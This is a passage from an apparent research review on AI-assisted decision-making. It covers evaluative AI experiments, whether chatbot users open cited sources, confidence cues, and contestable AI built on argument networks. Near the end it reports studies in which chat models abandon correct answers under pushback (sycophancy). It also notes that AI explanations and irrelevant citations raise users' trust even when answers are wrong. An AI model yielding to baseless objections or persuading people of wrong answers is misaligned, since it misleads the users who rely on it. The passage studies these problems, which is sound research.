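The Brier scores didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.154 after a correction for multiple tests). The evaluative group's score was numerically the worst and not much better than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% each time. People in that group also took about ten seconds longer per case than people with no help or only a recommendation. Ratings of mental effort were similar in all five groups.

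The designs may differ in quality even though the experiment found no significant difference. Based on the averages and spreads that Kornowicz reports, evaluative AI did worse than a recommendation alone by 0.057, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.09. These were the best and worst of five groups, chosen for comparison after the results were known, which exaggerates the difference, and each person judged only four cases. The gap isn't firm evidence that evaluative AI does harm, but it gives no reason to suspect a benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

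About 63% of the evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence in every case, usually within a few seconds of each other. The rest skipped at least some of it, as Miller had feared. But skipping can't explain the whole result, because someone who never opens the evidence is working without help, and the group with no help scored better than the evaluative group.

Kornowicz also asked participants how they had reached their estimates. Of those with no AI, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the person, and they named about three on average. In the evaluative group, 55% mentioned any, and they named 1.6 on average. Kornowicz suggests that the evaluative group may have left some of the thinking to the AI, which would be a serious problem for a design meant to make people reason for themselves. But people who had used an AI could also write about the AI, so naming fewer facts doesn't prove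 that they thought less.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The AI's accuracy may explain much of the difference. Evaluative AI did well in the experiment where the system was wrong half the time. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, close to the most favourable break-even point in the calculation above. Even if Kornowicz's participants had behaved like those of Le and colleagues, evaluative AI would have had almost no advantage. Participants also had little to gain from the AI, since its Brier score was 0.178 and people working alone scored 0.200.

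The two tasks also gave evaluative AI different amounts to do. House prices fell into three bands, so people could compare the evidence for one band with the evidence for the others. Income was either above the median or not, and with only two options, evidence for one is simply evidence against the other:

woe(not *h* | *x*) = −woe(*h* | *x*).

When the only options are a high or a low income, a person who sees all the evidence for and against a high income has already seen the case for a low one. So examining a second hypothesis, which is much of what Miller's design offers, adds nothing. Kornowicz suggests testing the framework on problems with more options, such as a diagnosis with several possible diseases.

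Le and colleagues showed the evidence for "low" from the start and let people switch to the other bands. Kornowicz showed no evidence until people asked for it, which is closer to Miller's idea of control. But in Kornowicz's experiment, the group that saw all the evidence immediately did numerically better than the group that had to ask. Control over the evidence may be a disadvantage when people don't know whether it is worth reading. Starting with one hypothesis, as Le and colleagues did, may lead people to anchor on it.

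Practice may also have mattered. Le and colleagues took participants through three examples with answers before the test. Kornowicz checked that participants understood the instructions but gave them no feedback on their estimates until they had finished. Kornowicz's participants had no experience of when the evidence was useful and only four cases in which to learn.

Both experiments used members of the public, so a difference in expertise doesn't explain why their results conflict. But using the public limits how well either experiment tests Miller's proposal, which depends on people bringing their own knowledge to the evidence. A dermatologist may know that a feature is irrelevant, but few people recruited online know much about house prices in Ames, Iowa, where the data came from.

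Earlier studies that gave people evidence without a recommendation are just as mixed. According to Kornowicz's review, Lai and Tan (2019) found that highlighted text improved people's judgements slightly, and that adding a recommendation improved them further. Carton and colleagues (2020), whose AI was less accurate than the participants, found no benefit from highlights, recommendations or both. The other half of Miller's proposal, in which the system narrows the options, has some support. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people labelled images more accurately when shown a short list of likely labels. A short list leaves people with fewer labels to check, but it doesn't help them check the one they choose.

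### Skin cancer and tests with doctors

Diagnosis suits evaluative AI better than predicting house prices does, because it involves many options and people with relevant expertise. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) adapts the weight-of-evidence method to images and introduces EvaSkan, a web tool for skin cancer. The user uploads a magnified skin photograph and selects a possible diagnosis, and the tool shows the visual features that count for and against it. A tutorial for a study of the tool, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, describes seven possible diagnoses. Participants didn't have to examine all seven, but had to say how likely each one was.

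The study compared this version with one that gave recommendations, and interviewers then asked participants how they had reached their diagnoses. Its supplement, *Domain 2*, lists seven visual features that the tool used as evidence, including reddish structures, whitish veils, and irregular dots and globules. Another is hair, which Le and colleagues had said a clinician should ignore. A clinician who sees hair listed as evidence can discount it, but if the tool gave only a diagnosis, hair might influence it without anyone noticing. Two other features are both labelled "irregular pigmentation", so a clinician would need to look at the highlighted areas to tell them apart.

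The interviewers also asked whether participants had used evidence they found themselves in the original photograph. Using such evidence is a better sign of verification than reading the tool's weights, because the photograph doesn't depend on the model. A tool might detect a whitish veil where there is none, and its calculations would then be correct but irrelevant.

*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a prototype meant to address this problem. Its designers warn that people may fixate on a few pieces of evidence without checking whether the AI extracted them correctly. In their tool, doctors can correct the evidence, add observations, and move items between the supporting and contradicting lists. Such corrections could help with deceptive evidence when the system has detected something incorrectly, but they wouldn't help a doctor who has no reason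 to doubt the evidence.

A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested explanations from language models, though not evaluative AI. The researchers gave 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians AI help in diagnosing skin diseases, and both groups generally became more accurate. But according to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, members of the public deferred to the language model even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors.

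HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The language model's explanations made people more confident even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. They also relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

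These results count against the idea that experts always do better with reasons than with a recommendation. They are weaker evidence against Miller's view, because the explanations argued for a single prediction, as Bluster would. A fair test would compare the accuracy of doctors given equally detailed evidence for and against several diagnoses with that of doctors who see only a prediction. The finding about timing fits Miller's view that people should start from their own hypothesis. The study's findings suggest asking users to commit to one before they see any AI output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had tested much the same sequence in 2021, ending with a recommendation.

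## Do people check AI answers when the sources are shown?

Evaluative AI exists mostly as research prototypes, but ordinary chatbots already attach sources to many of their answers. Users can verify a claim against its source because the chatbot didn't write the source. This check works only if they open the source, find the relevant passage and notice when it disagrees with the answer.

### What people say and what they do

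Most chatbot users say they check chatbots' answers, including about two-thirds of those in Pyae's survey. In that survey, 68% said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its responses, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Few people asked the chatbot how confident it was.

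Recordings of behaviour, however, suggest that users often don't check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and judged whether the answers were accurate. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every chatbot, and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Even so, the students' satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

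The surveys and the recordings don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys measure how many people check answers and the recordings measure how many answers get checked. Someone who checks one important answer in ten can honestly say that they double-check. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 42% of the 197 participants whose answers came with citations checked at least one citation, but together they checked the citations on only 10% of the answers.

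Pyae also asked about checking answers before acting on them, whereas the students had no reason to act on an answer about why leaves change colour. A record of clicks on the chatbot's references also doesn't show when people verify an answer by searching the web or asking a friend.

People may say they check sources more often than they do because they think they should, and a click doesn't show that someone read or understood the page. Ouyang and Narechania's study was also small and used chatbots from July 2025.

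People may also check sources more when they are being watched. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first observed 16 people who described their thoughts aloud as they used ChatGPT. The rate of clicking on sources was 64%, compared with 26% in a later online experiment with no observer. The tasks differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people check as carefully at home as in front of a researcher.

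### What unread citations do

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw valid citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer. Others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

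Ding and colleagues report that answers with citations received higher trust ratings, and that one citation raised trust about as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than valid ones did. The same model wrote the answers in every group, so a team with a trust target could have moved closer to it just by adding irrelevant links.

Trust was lower when people had checked a citation. When they had checked random citations, their trust in the answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. In this experiment, checking only meant hovering over a number to see a web address. That is enough to notice an irrelevant source, such as a car repair page cited in an answer about the moon, but not to confirm a claim.

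Participants chose whether to check, so the ratings may be lower because checking exposed bad citations or because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it. Ding and colleagues prefer the second explanation, which follows from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

Kim and colleagues measured whether sources help people answer correctly. In their online experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The links led to real, generally accurate pages. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is the sensitivity, *d′*, calculated from those averages.

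| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

The values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

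Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, which is what verification support is meant to do. But the improvement was small, and people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong.

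Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click and about 20% when there were no sources. Most people who clicked therefore still got the answer wrong, even though the pages they opened were generally accurate. Clicking may not have caused the difference, because more careful people may both click more and answer better.

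### Evidence in the same window

People may ignore links partly because following one takes them away from what they are doing. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict had two evidence documents beside it, which participants could click to open without leaving the page. They could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

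This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They rejected 64% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.0.

Easier access to the evidence is only one possible reason these results differ from Kim and colleagues'. People may be more inclined to look at evidence when fact-checking than when answering a trivia question. Participants also had instructions to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, and the option to do more research made it easy to reject a verdict. Because everyone could open the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions.

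The study does show that explanations can lead people to read less of the evidence. Of the people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those who also saw a written explanation, depending on its type. Reading less didn't noticeably hurt them, since all three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates. The explanations quoted or summarised specific parts of the documents, so readers could see what to compare.

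People who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less (*r* = −.29) and the explanations more (*r* = .26). Pyae found no such link between trust and checking, but Pyae asked about chatbots in general, while Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked about a system whose verdicts people had just examined. Someone who had caught that system making mistakes would have reason both to trust it less and to keep reading the evidence.

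The researchers left out the names of the sources so that familiar names wouldn't sway participants. Participants complained, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. Users who have easy access to evidence therefore still have to decide whether to believe it.

### Documents, passages and explanations

In an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check the same AI answers. In the task, which is common in research and law, an AI system extracts facts from documents and a person confirms them before they go into a table.

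The documents were three news articles about protecting threatened animals. For each article, an AI model filled in five fields, such as the location of the study and its main finding. All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong versions. One article reported that putting out food for predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong version was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

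The 162 participants were members of the public, split evenly into three groups. One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third had an explanation written by an AI model and couldn't see the article.

Irons and colleagues report average times, accuracy and acceptance rates. They also compared how well the groups did on wrong answers alone, and the explanation group did significantly worse than both others. The detection rates themselves can be derived from the averages. Let *A* be accuracy and *R* the share of answers accepted, with *H* and *F* again the shares of wrong and right answers rejected. With 30% of answers wrong,

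*A* = 0.7(1 − *F*) + 0.3*H*  and  *R* = 0.7(1 − *F*) + 0.3(1 − *H*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *F* and leaves

*H* = ½ + (*A* − *R*)/0.6.

For the explanation group, that is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 40%. The rows marked "derived" come from this calculation and are approximate.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
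| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers rejected (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* (derived) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. For every 100 answers, the explanation group would accept about 18 wrong ones, compared with 8 for the full-article group and 6 for the passage group. The explanation group offset most of these extra mistakes by rejecting hardly any right answers.

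The explanations would look even better with a more accurate AI system. If the rejection rates stayed the same, the explanation group would overtake the full-article group in overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 82% of the time, but the explanation group would still miss about 60% of the errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of verification when most of the outputs are right.

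The derived values of *d′* are close together, so the explanations seem to have changed how willing people were to reject an answer more than how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. But people may have behaved differently despite the similar values. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, yet for some wrong answers it explained why they were incorrect. Participants who followed the explanations would have rejected those answers and accepted nearly everything else, which fits the pattern in the table. In that case, *d′* would largely reflect the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not the participants'.

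The instructions to participants may have encouraged them to follow the explanations. They said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but that AI was actually told to defend the answer. An AI told to look for errors might have helped more.

Trust in the answers was also clearly highest in the explanation group, even though all three groups judged answers from the same set. Across all participants, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers (*r* = .57). The explanations did at least as well as the other kinds of support on trust, speed and ease of use, but did worst at helping people catch errors.

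### Gathering information and making the judgement

Irons and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from research on automation, between machines that only gather information for a person and machines that also make the judgement. Automating the gathering often improves performance. When a machine makes the judgement, people tend to pay less attention, know less about the situation and become worse at noticing the machine's mistakes. The passages only provided information, while the explanations also provided a conclusion.

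The distinction is useful but not sharp, because choosing three paragraphs also requires judging what matters. The search used the words of the AI's answer, so it favoured paragraphs that resembled the answer over ones that might contradict it. This does little harm when someone is checking a simple fact. If the answer says a study took place in Canada and all three paragraphs are about Scotland, they have good reason to reject it.

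Passages are less helpful when an answer combines information from several parts of a document. Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a location, from synthesised ones, such as a list of threats to an animal. The type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. On synthesised answers, the full-article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the passage group, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = .08).

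The passage group accepted fewer synthesised answers than the full-article group. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. Rejecting such answers would be reasonable for someone who could then open the full document, but these participants couldn't. Letting people go from the passages to the article might therefore lead them to reject fewer correct answers. The comparison between simple and synthesised answers was exploratory and covered only five kinds of field.

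The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people would open the support, because the researchers left out articles for which participants had not used it enough. In the passage and explanation groups, enough meant opening it for at least four of the five answers. Professional data curators might also examine the answers more carefully than members of the public who had no use for the finished table.

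### Confidence labels and highlighted doubts

If people won't check everything, a system could show them what to check. The simplest cue is a confidence label on the whole answer, but people interpret these labels differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about designs that included labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

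The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others, such as one that recommended watering a snake plant every day. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources, and others had no indicator.

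On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence cue, the average rating was 3.77 when the cue showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The cue therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was correct.

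The type of indicator also had small effects on trust, but these disappeared once participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, and trust then depended mostly on correctness. Participants saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so these results concern first impressions rather than verification. The confidence cues were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, so the experiment couldn't show how much an accurate cue would help.

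More detailed cues mark the doubtful parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. The last saw individual words shaded by how unsure the model had been when it produced them. Everyone could open links or search the web from the same screen.

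| | No cue | Whole answer | Separate arguments | Individual words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the cues improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. Part of the problem may be that a model can split probability between two synonyms while assigning high probability to the fact they express, or assign high probability to every word of a false statement.

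The diagram of arguments reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no cue, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. But the scores came from the model that wrote the answer, so these people relied on the model's scores for its own answer instead of independent evidence.

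Some evidence suggests the diagram helped people decide where to check. Those who saw it ran web searches on about 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. For people with no cue, the two rates did not differ significantly. The better-targeted searching didn't lead to more correct answers, but it would be valuable if it saved effort without letting more errors through.

The people with no cue opened links about twice as often as those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Answers to medical questions may seem more worth checking, and the search panel next to the answer may have reminded people that they could check it. So a low click rate in one study doesn't show that users rarely open links in general.

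People may also be less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only a few questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

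Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. Readers can confirm a contradiction themselves, whereas a confidence score requires them to rely on the model's estimate of its own reliability. But highlighting may also make people too suspicious. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a response reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct responses.

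### Does it help to show the evidence first?

Most chatbots put references inside or after the answer. Ouyang and Narechania found that only two of the nine they examined, including Claude, placed references before the answer. Kim and colleagues recommend highlighting sources or moving them above the explanation, but they didn't test either change.

The case for showing evidence before the answer is that the answer affects how people read the evidence. Someone who has already seen "yes" may stop at the first sentence that supports it. The skin-disease study in *Nature Medicine* gives this some support, because seeing the AI's explanation early increased people's reliance on it. But the study didn't test the timing of independent evidence.

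In the first pilot sessions for their experiment, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. Participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked whether to use the AI's verdict, which drew participants' attention back to the AI. Only three people took part before the change, but their behaviour suggests that people who work through the evidence themselves may avoid the AI's mistakes while getting less help from it.

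People may not all want to consult the AI and the data in the same order. In a study of *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, a browser extension for checking claims based on data, 22 people could choose between an automatic verdict, an AI chat, a table of the data and a tool for drawing charts. Some began with the AI and confirmed its conclusion by hand, some began with the data and used the AI as a supplement, and others moved between the two. Participants mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions. Because they chose their own order, the study can't show whether starting with the data led to better judgements.

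A more radical design never states the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, lists a test of this format, which it calls the "implicit answer". The advice on a logic or estimation problem contains what users need, but they have to work out which answer it supports. This forces them to read the reasoning, but they can still do so without checking whether it is correct.

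None of these studies isolated the effect of order, so the benefit of putting sources first remains a plausible guess. To test it, researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence and AI answers, randomly vary which came first, and record how many right and wrong answers people rejected. The evidence is better for making the relevant passages easy to access and showing them without an AI's verdict.

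## What makes an AI output contestable?

An AI output is contestable if a person can challenge its grounds and a sound challenge changes the result. A user who finds that a source contradicts an AI system's answer has caught an error but has not yet corrected it. The woman with the tax assistant can delete the receipt it counted twice. But if the assistant puts the receipt back when it recalculates the return, or makes the same mistake next year, she has gained little by checking.

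*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) lists four requirements for contestable AI. The system must explain its outputs, the person must have grounds for objecting, the two must have a way to interact, and the system must be able to correct whatever the person successfully challenges. Most explanation tools meet only the first. Some tell a rejected loan applicant what to change to get the loan next time, which assumes that the rejection was correct.

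Their main example is a set of rules for granting loans. Applicants who have a job and no career breaks count as continuously employed, and only they get a loan. Suppose the system refuses a woman who took parental leave. She can object to the refusal, or to the step that treated her leave as a career break. A regulator can object to the rule, which affects everyone who has taken leave. To challenge more than the refusal, she and the regulator need to know how the system reached it. A list of influential factors that includes "career break" doesn't show how the system used that fact.

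### Users and people subject to decisions

A loan officer who uses the system can overrule it, but the applicant can't and may never see its output, so she needs the bank to hear her objection and act on it.

European law gives some rights to people in the applicant's position. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to fully automated decisions protections that include the right to contest the decision, as Leofante and colleagues note. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation may provide grounds for a challenge,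 but Article 86 doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so it appears to apply already, but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

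### How computational argumentation works

In an ordinary chat, a person can object to an answer, but nothing guarantees that a good objection will change it. The leading technical proposal, computational argumentation, represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. A fixed rule then determines which conclusion they support.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) combines this approach with language models. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. A formula called DF-QuAD then combines the scores into a strength for the claim, and the system accepts the claim if its strength is above 0.5.

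Let *v* be the claim's own base score, *s* the combined strength of its supporters and *t* the combined strength of its attackers. Then

strength = *v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *t*) if *s* is at least *t*, and

strength = *v* − *v*(*t* − *s*) if *t* is greater.

To combine several arguments on the same side, the formula subtracts each strength from 1, multiplies the results and subtracts the product from 1. Two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.5, therefore have a combined strength of 0.75.

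In a made-up example, the tax assistant evaluates the claim that a woman can deduct the cost of her home office. The claim starts with a strength of 0.5. It is supported by the argument that she uses the room only for work, which scores 0.8, and attacked by the argument that her employer also gives her a desk, which scores 0.4. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the system accepts the deduction.

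But she knows that guests sleep in the room, so she cuts the supporter's score to 0.2. The attacker is now stronger, the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the system rejects the deduction. She could get the same result by adding the fact about the guests as an argument against the supporter, which would also record her reason.

| What the user does | Support | Attack | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
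| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Cuts the supporter to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Adds an argument of 0.75 against the supporter | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Adds an argument of 0.5 against the claim | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

This design makes the explanation faithful, because the system calculates its verdict from the same arguments and scores it shows the user. Fok and Weld thought faithfulness mattered less than verifiability for checking a single answer. Faithfulness matters more when a user contests an answer, since correcting a reason may change nothing if the system never used it.

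Freedman and colleagues also proved that raising the score of an argument for the claim never weakens the claim, and raising the score of an argument against it never strengthens it. The same holds for adding arguments. However, a challenge may have no effect. If one supporting argument has a strength of 1, the combined support stays at 1 whatever the user does to the other supporting arguments.

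### Which changes can alter a verdict

Some argument networks also weight the links between arguments to represent how relevant one argument is to another. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reach a chosen verdict by adjusting these weights without changing the base scores.

They proved that, in networks without loops, a claim can reach any strength between a minimum and a maximum. In the tax example, the claim would rise to 0.9 if the woman gave the attacker no weight, and fall to 0.3 if she gave the supporter none. If the model had instead given the claim a base score of 0.6 and offered no arguments against it, no change of weights could bring it below 0.6. To reverse the verdict, she would have to add an argument of her own or change the claim's base score.

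They also measure how much the claim's strength changes when one argument's weight changes slightly. In the tax example, changing the supporting argument's weight has twice the effect of an equal change to the attacking argument's weight, so a mistake in the supporting argument's weight is more likely to affect the verdict. A person with little time could check that argument first.

Their algorithm finds weights that produce a desired result, and it succeeded on every randomly generated network built to resemble a recommender system. Starting from the desired result makes sense for a film recommender, where the right answer depends on the user's preferences, but deciding whether a tax deduction is allowed and then looking for weights to justify that decision is rationalisation.

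### Correcting one case or many

The woman's correction is a local contestation, because it changes only her case. A global contestation changes reasoning that the system also applies to other cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to allow global contestation. ArgEval reads documents such as clinical guidelines and builds a general network of arguments for each treatment. Every argument has a condition, such as a low score for physical functioning. For each patient, the system drops the arguments whose conditions don't apply and calculates a result from the rest.

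They tested it on 360 invented patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and nine possible treatments. For one patient, a version of the system recommended surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy when neither was suitable. The researchers adjusted the scores of several arguments about radiotherapy. They also reworded two descriptions so the system would treat the tumour's location in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as ruling out surgery. Across all patients, the share of recommendations matching the reference answers rose from 80% to 88%.

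A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, which helps explain why the corrections had such a wide effect. The researchers also knew the right answers, knew the system well and had chosen a version that performed only moderately well. A doctor might not find the same faults, and a mistaken correction could spread to other patients as easily as a good one.

### Arguments for evaluative AI

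*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes argument networks as a basis for Miller's evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against each option. The weight-of-evidence method that Le and colleagues used connects each fact directly to a hypothesis. In an argument network, facts can also support or attack one another, and one hypothesis can count as evidence for another. For example, a high fever may suggest pneumonia, which may be a reason to prescribe antibiotics. A doctor who disagreed with a score or a connection could change it and see how this affected the options.

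They also suggest principles for such a system. For instance, more evidence for an option should never lower its rank, and two options with the same evidence should rank equally. Several existing formulas meet these two conditions, but it is unclear whether any of them keeps the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly.

The ranking departs from Miller's interface for skin lesions, which had none. Yin, Miller and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preference and leave the decision to the human. But a busy doctor may treat the first item as a recommendation, which would bring back the problem that evaluative AI was meant to solve.

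### What researchers have tested

None of these papers tested whether contestability helps users make better decisions. Leofante and colleagues and Yin, Miller and colleagues wrote position papers without experiments. Freedman and colleagues measured the models' accuracy, Yin, Potyka and colleagues used artificial networks, and Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves. Leofante and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Yurrita and colleagues, which found that contestability can affect how fair people think an AI system is. But people may consider a system fairer without catching or correcting more of its mistakes.

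Working interfaces now exist for such tests. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes one that lets users change an argument's score with a slider or add their own arguments. Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, describe a chat system that shows an editable map of arguments beside each answer. They plan to study whether the maps help people detect errors that researchers have inserted.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, say researchers also need to find out whether correcting an AI system's arguments takes longer than working without the system. The tax example had two arguments, but a real decision could have dozens, each with a score to assess.

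### Scores from the model and mistakes from users

The formula is transparent, but the numbers in it come from the language model. When Freedman and colleagues asked a model whether Spain had once banned Kepler's works, the model gave 0.70 to an opposing argument that began "Without access to precise historical records". Missing records justify uncertainty, but they aren't evidence that there was no ban. A user can see the score but not why the model assigned it.

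The accuracy results suggest that the claim's base score may matter more than the arguments. On medical claims, the older model GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it supplied that score along with one argument on each side. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell to 74%. With no arguments, GPT-4o's confidence in the claim gave 82% accuracy. So in this test, the arguments, which users could dispute most easily, added little to accuracy. Glassbox doesn't let users edit the claim.

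Users can also be wrong. The proof that challenges never backfire covers only which way a challenge moves the claim, and the formula treats a false argument exactly like a true one with the same score. If the woman had wrongly believed that she used the room only for work, she could have argued her way to a deduction she wasn't entitled to.

People subject to a decision may also have a strong incentive to win a challenge to it. Yin, Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people may supply misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident. They suggest restricting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. But if a bank controlled those weights, it could discount an applicant's objection before considering it.

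After a user submits changes, Nowak and colleagues' Glassbox instructs the model to either adopt them or justify keeping its original map. This could protect a correct answer from a bad objection, but it means the model judges challenges to its own reasoning.

### When a chatbot yields to any pushback

Language models often judge such challenges badly. A chatbot that changes its answer whenever someone objects isn't contestable, because a baseless objection works as well as a sound one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which asking chat models "Are you sure?" made them drop between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

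Yielding also has a benefit, because some of the answers models abandon are wrong. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both effects in small open models. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, Lee told it, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and let it reason before answering again. The table gives the results for replies of up to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

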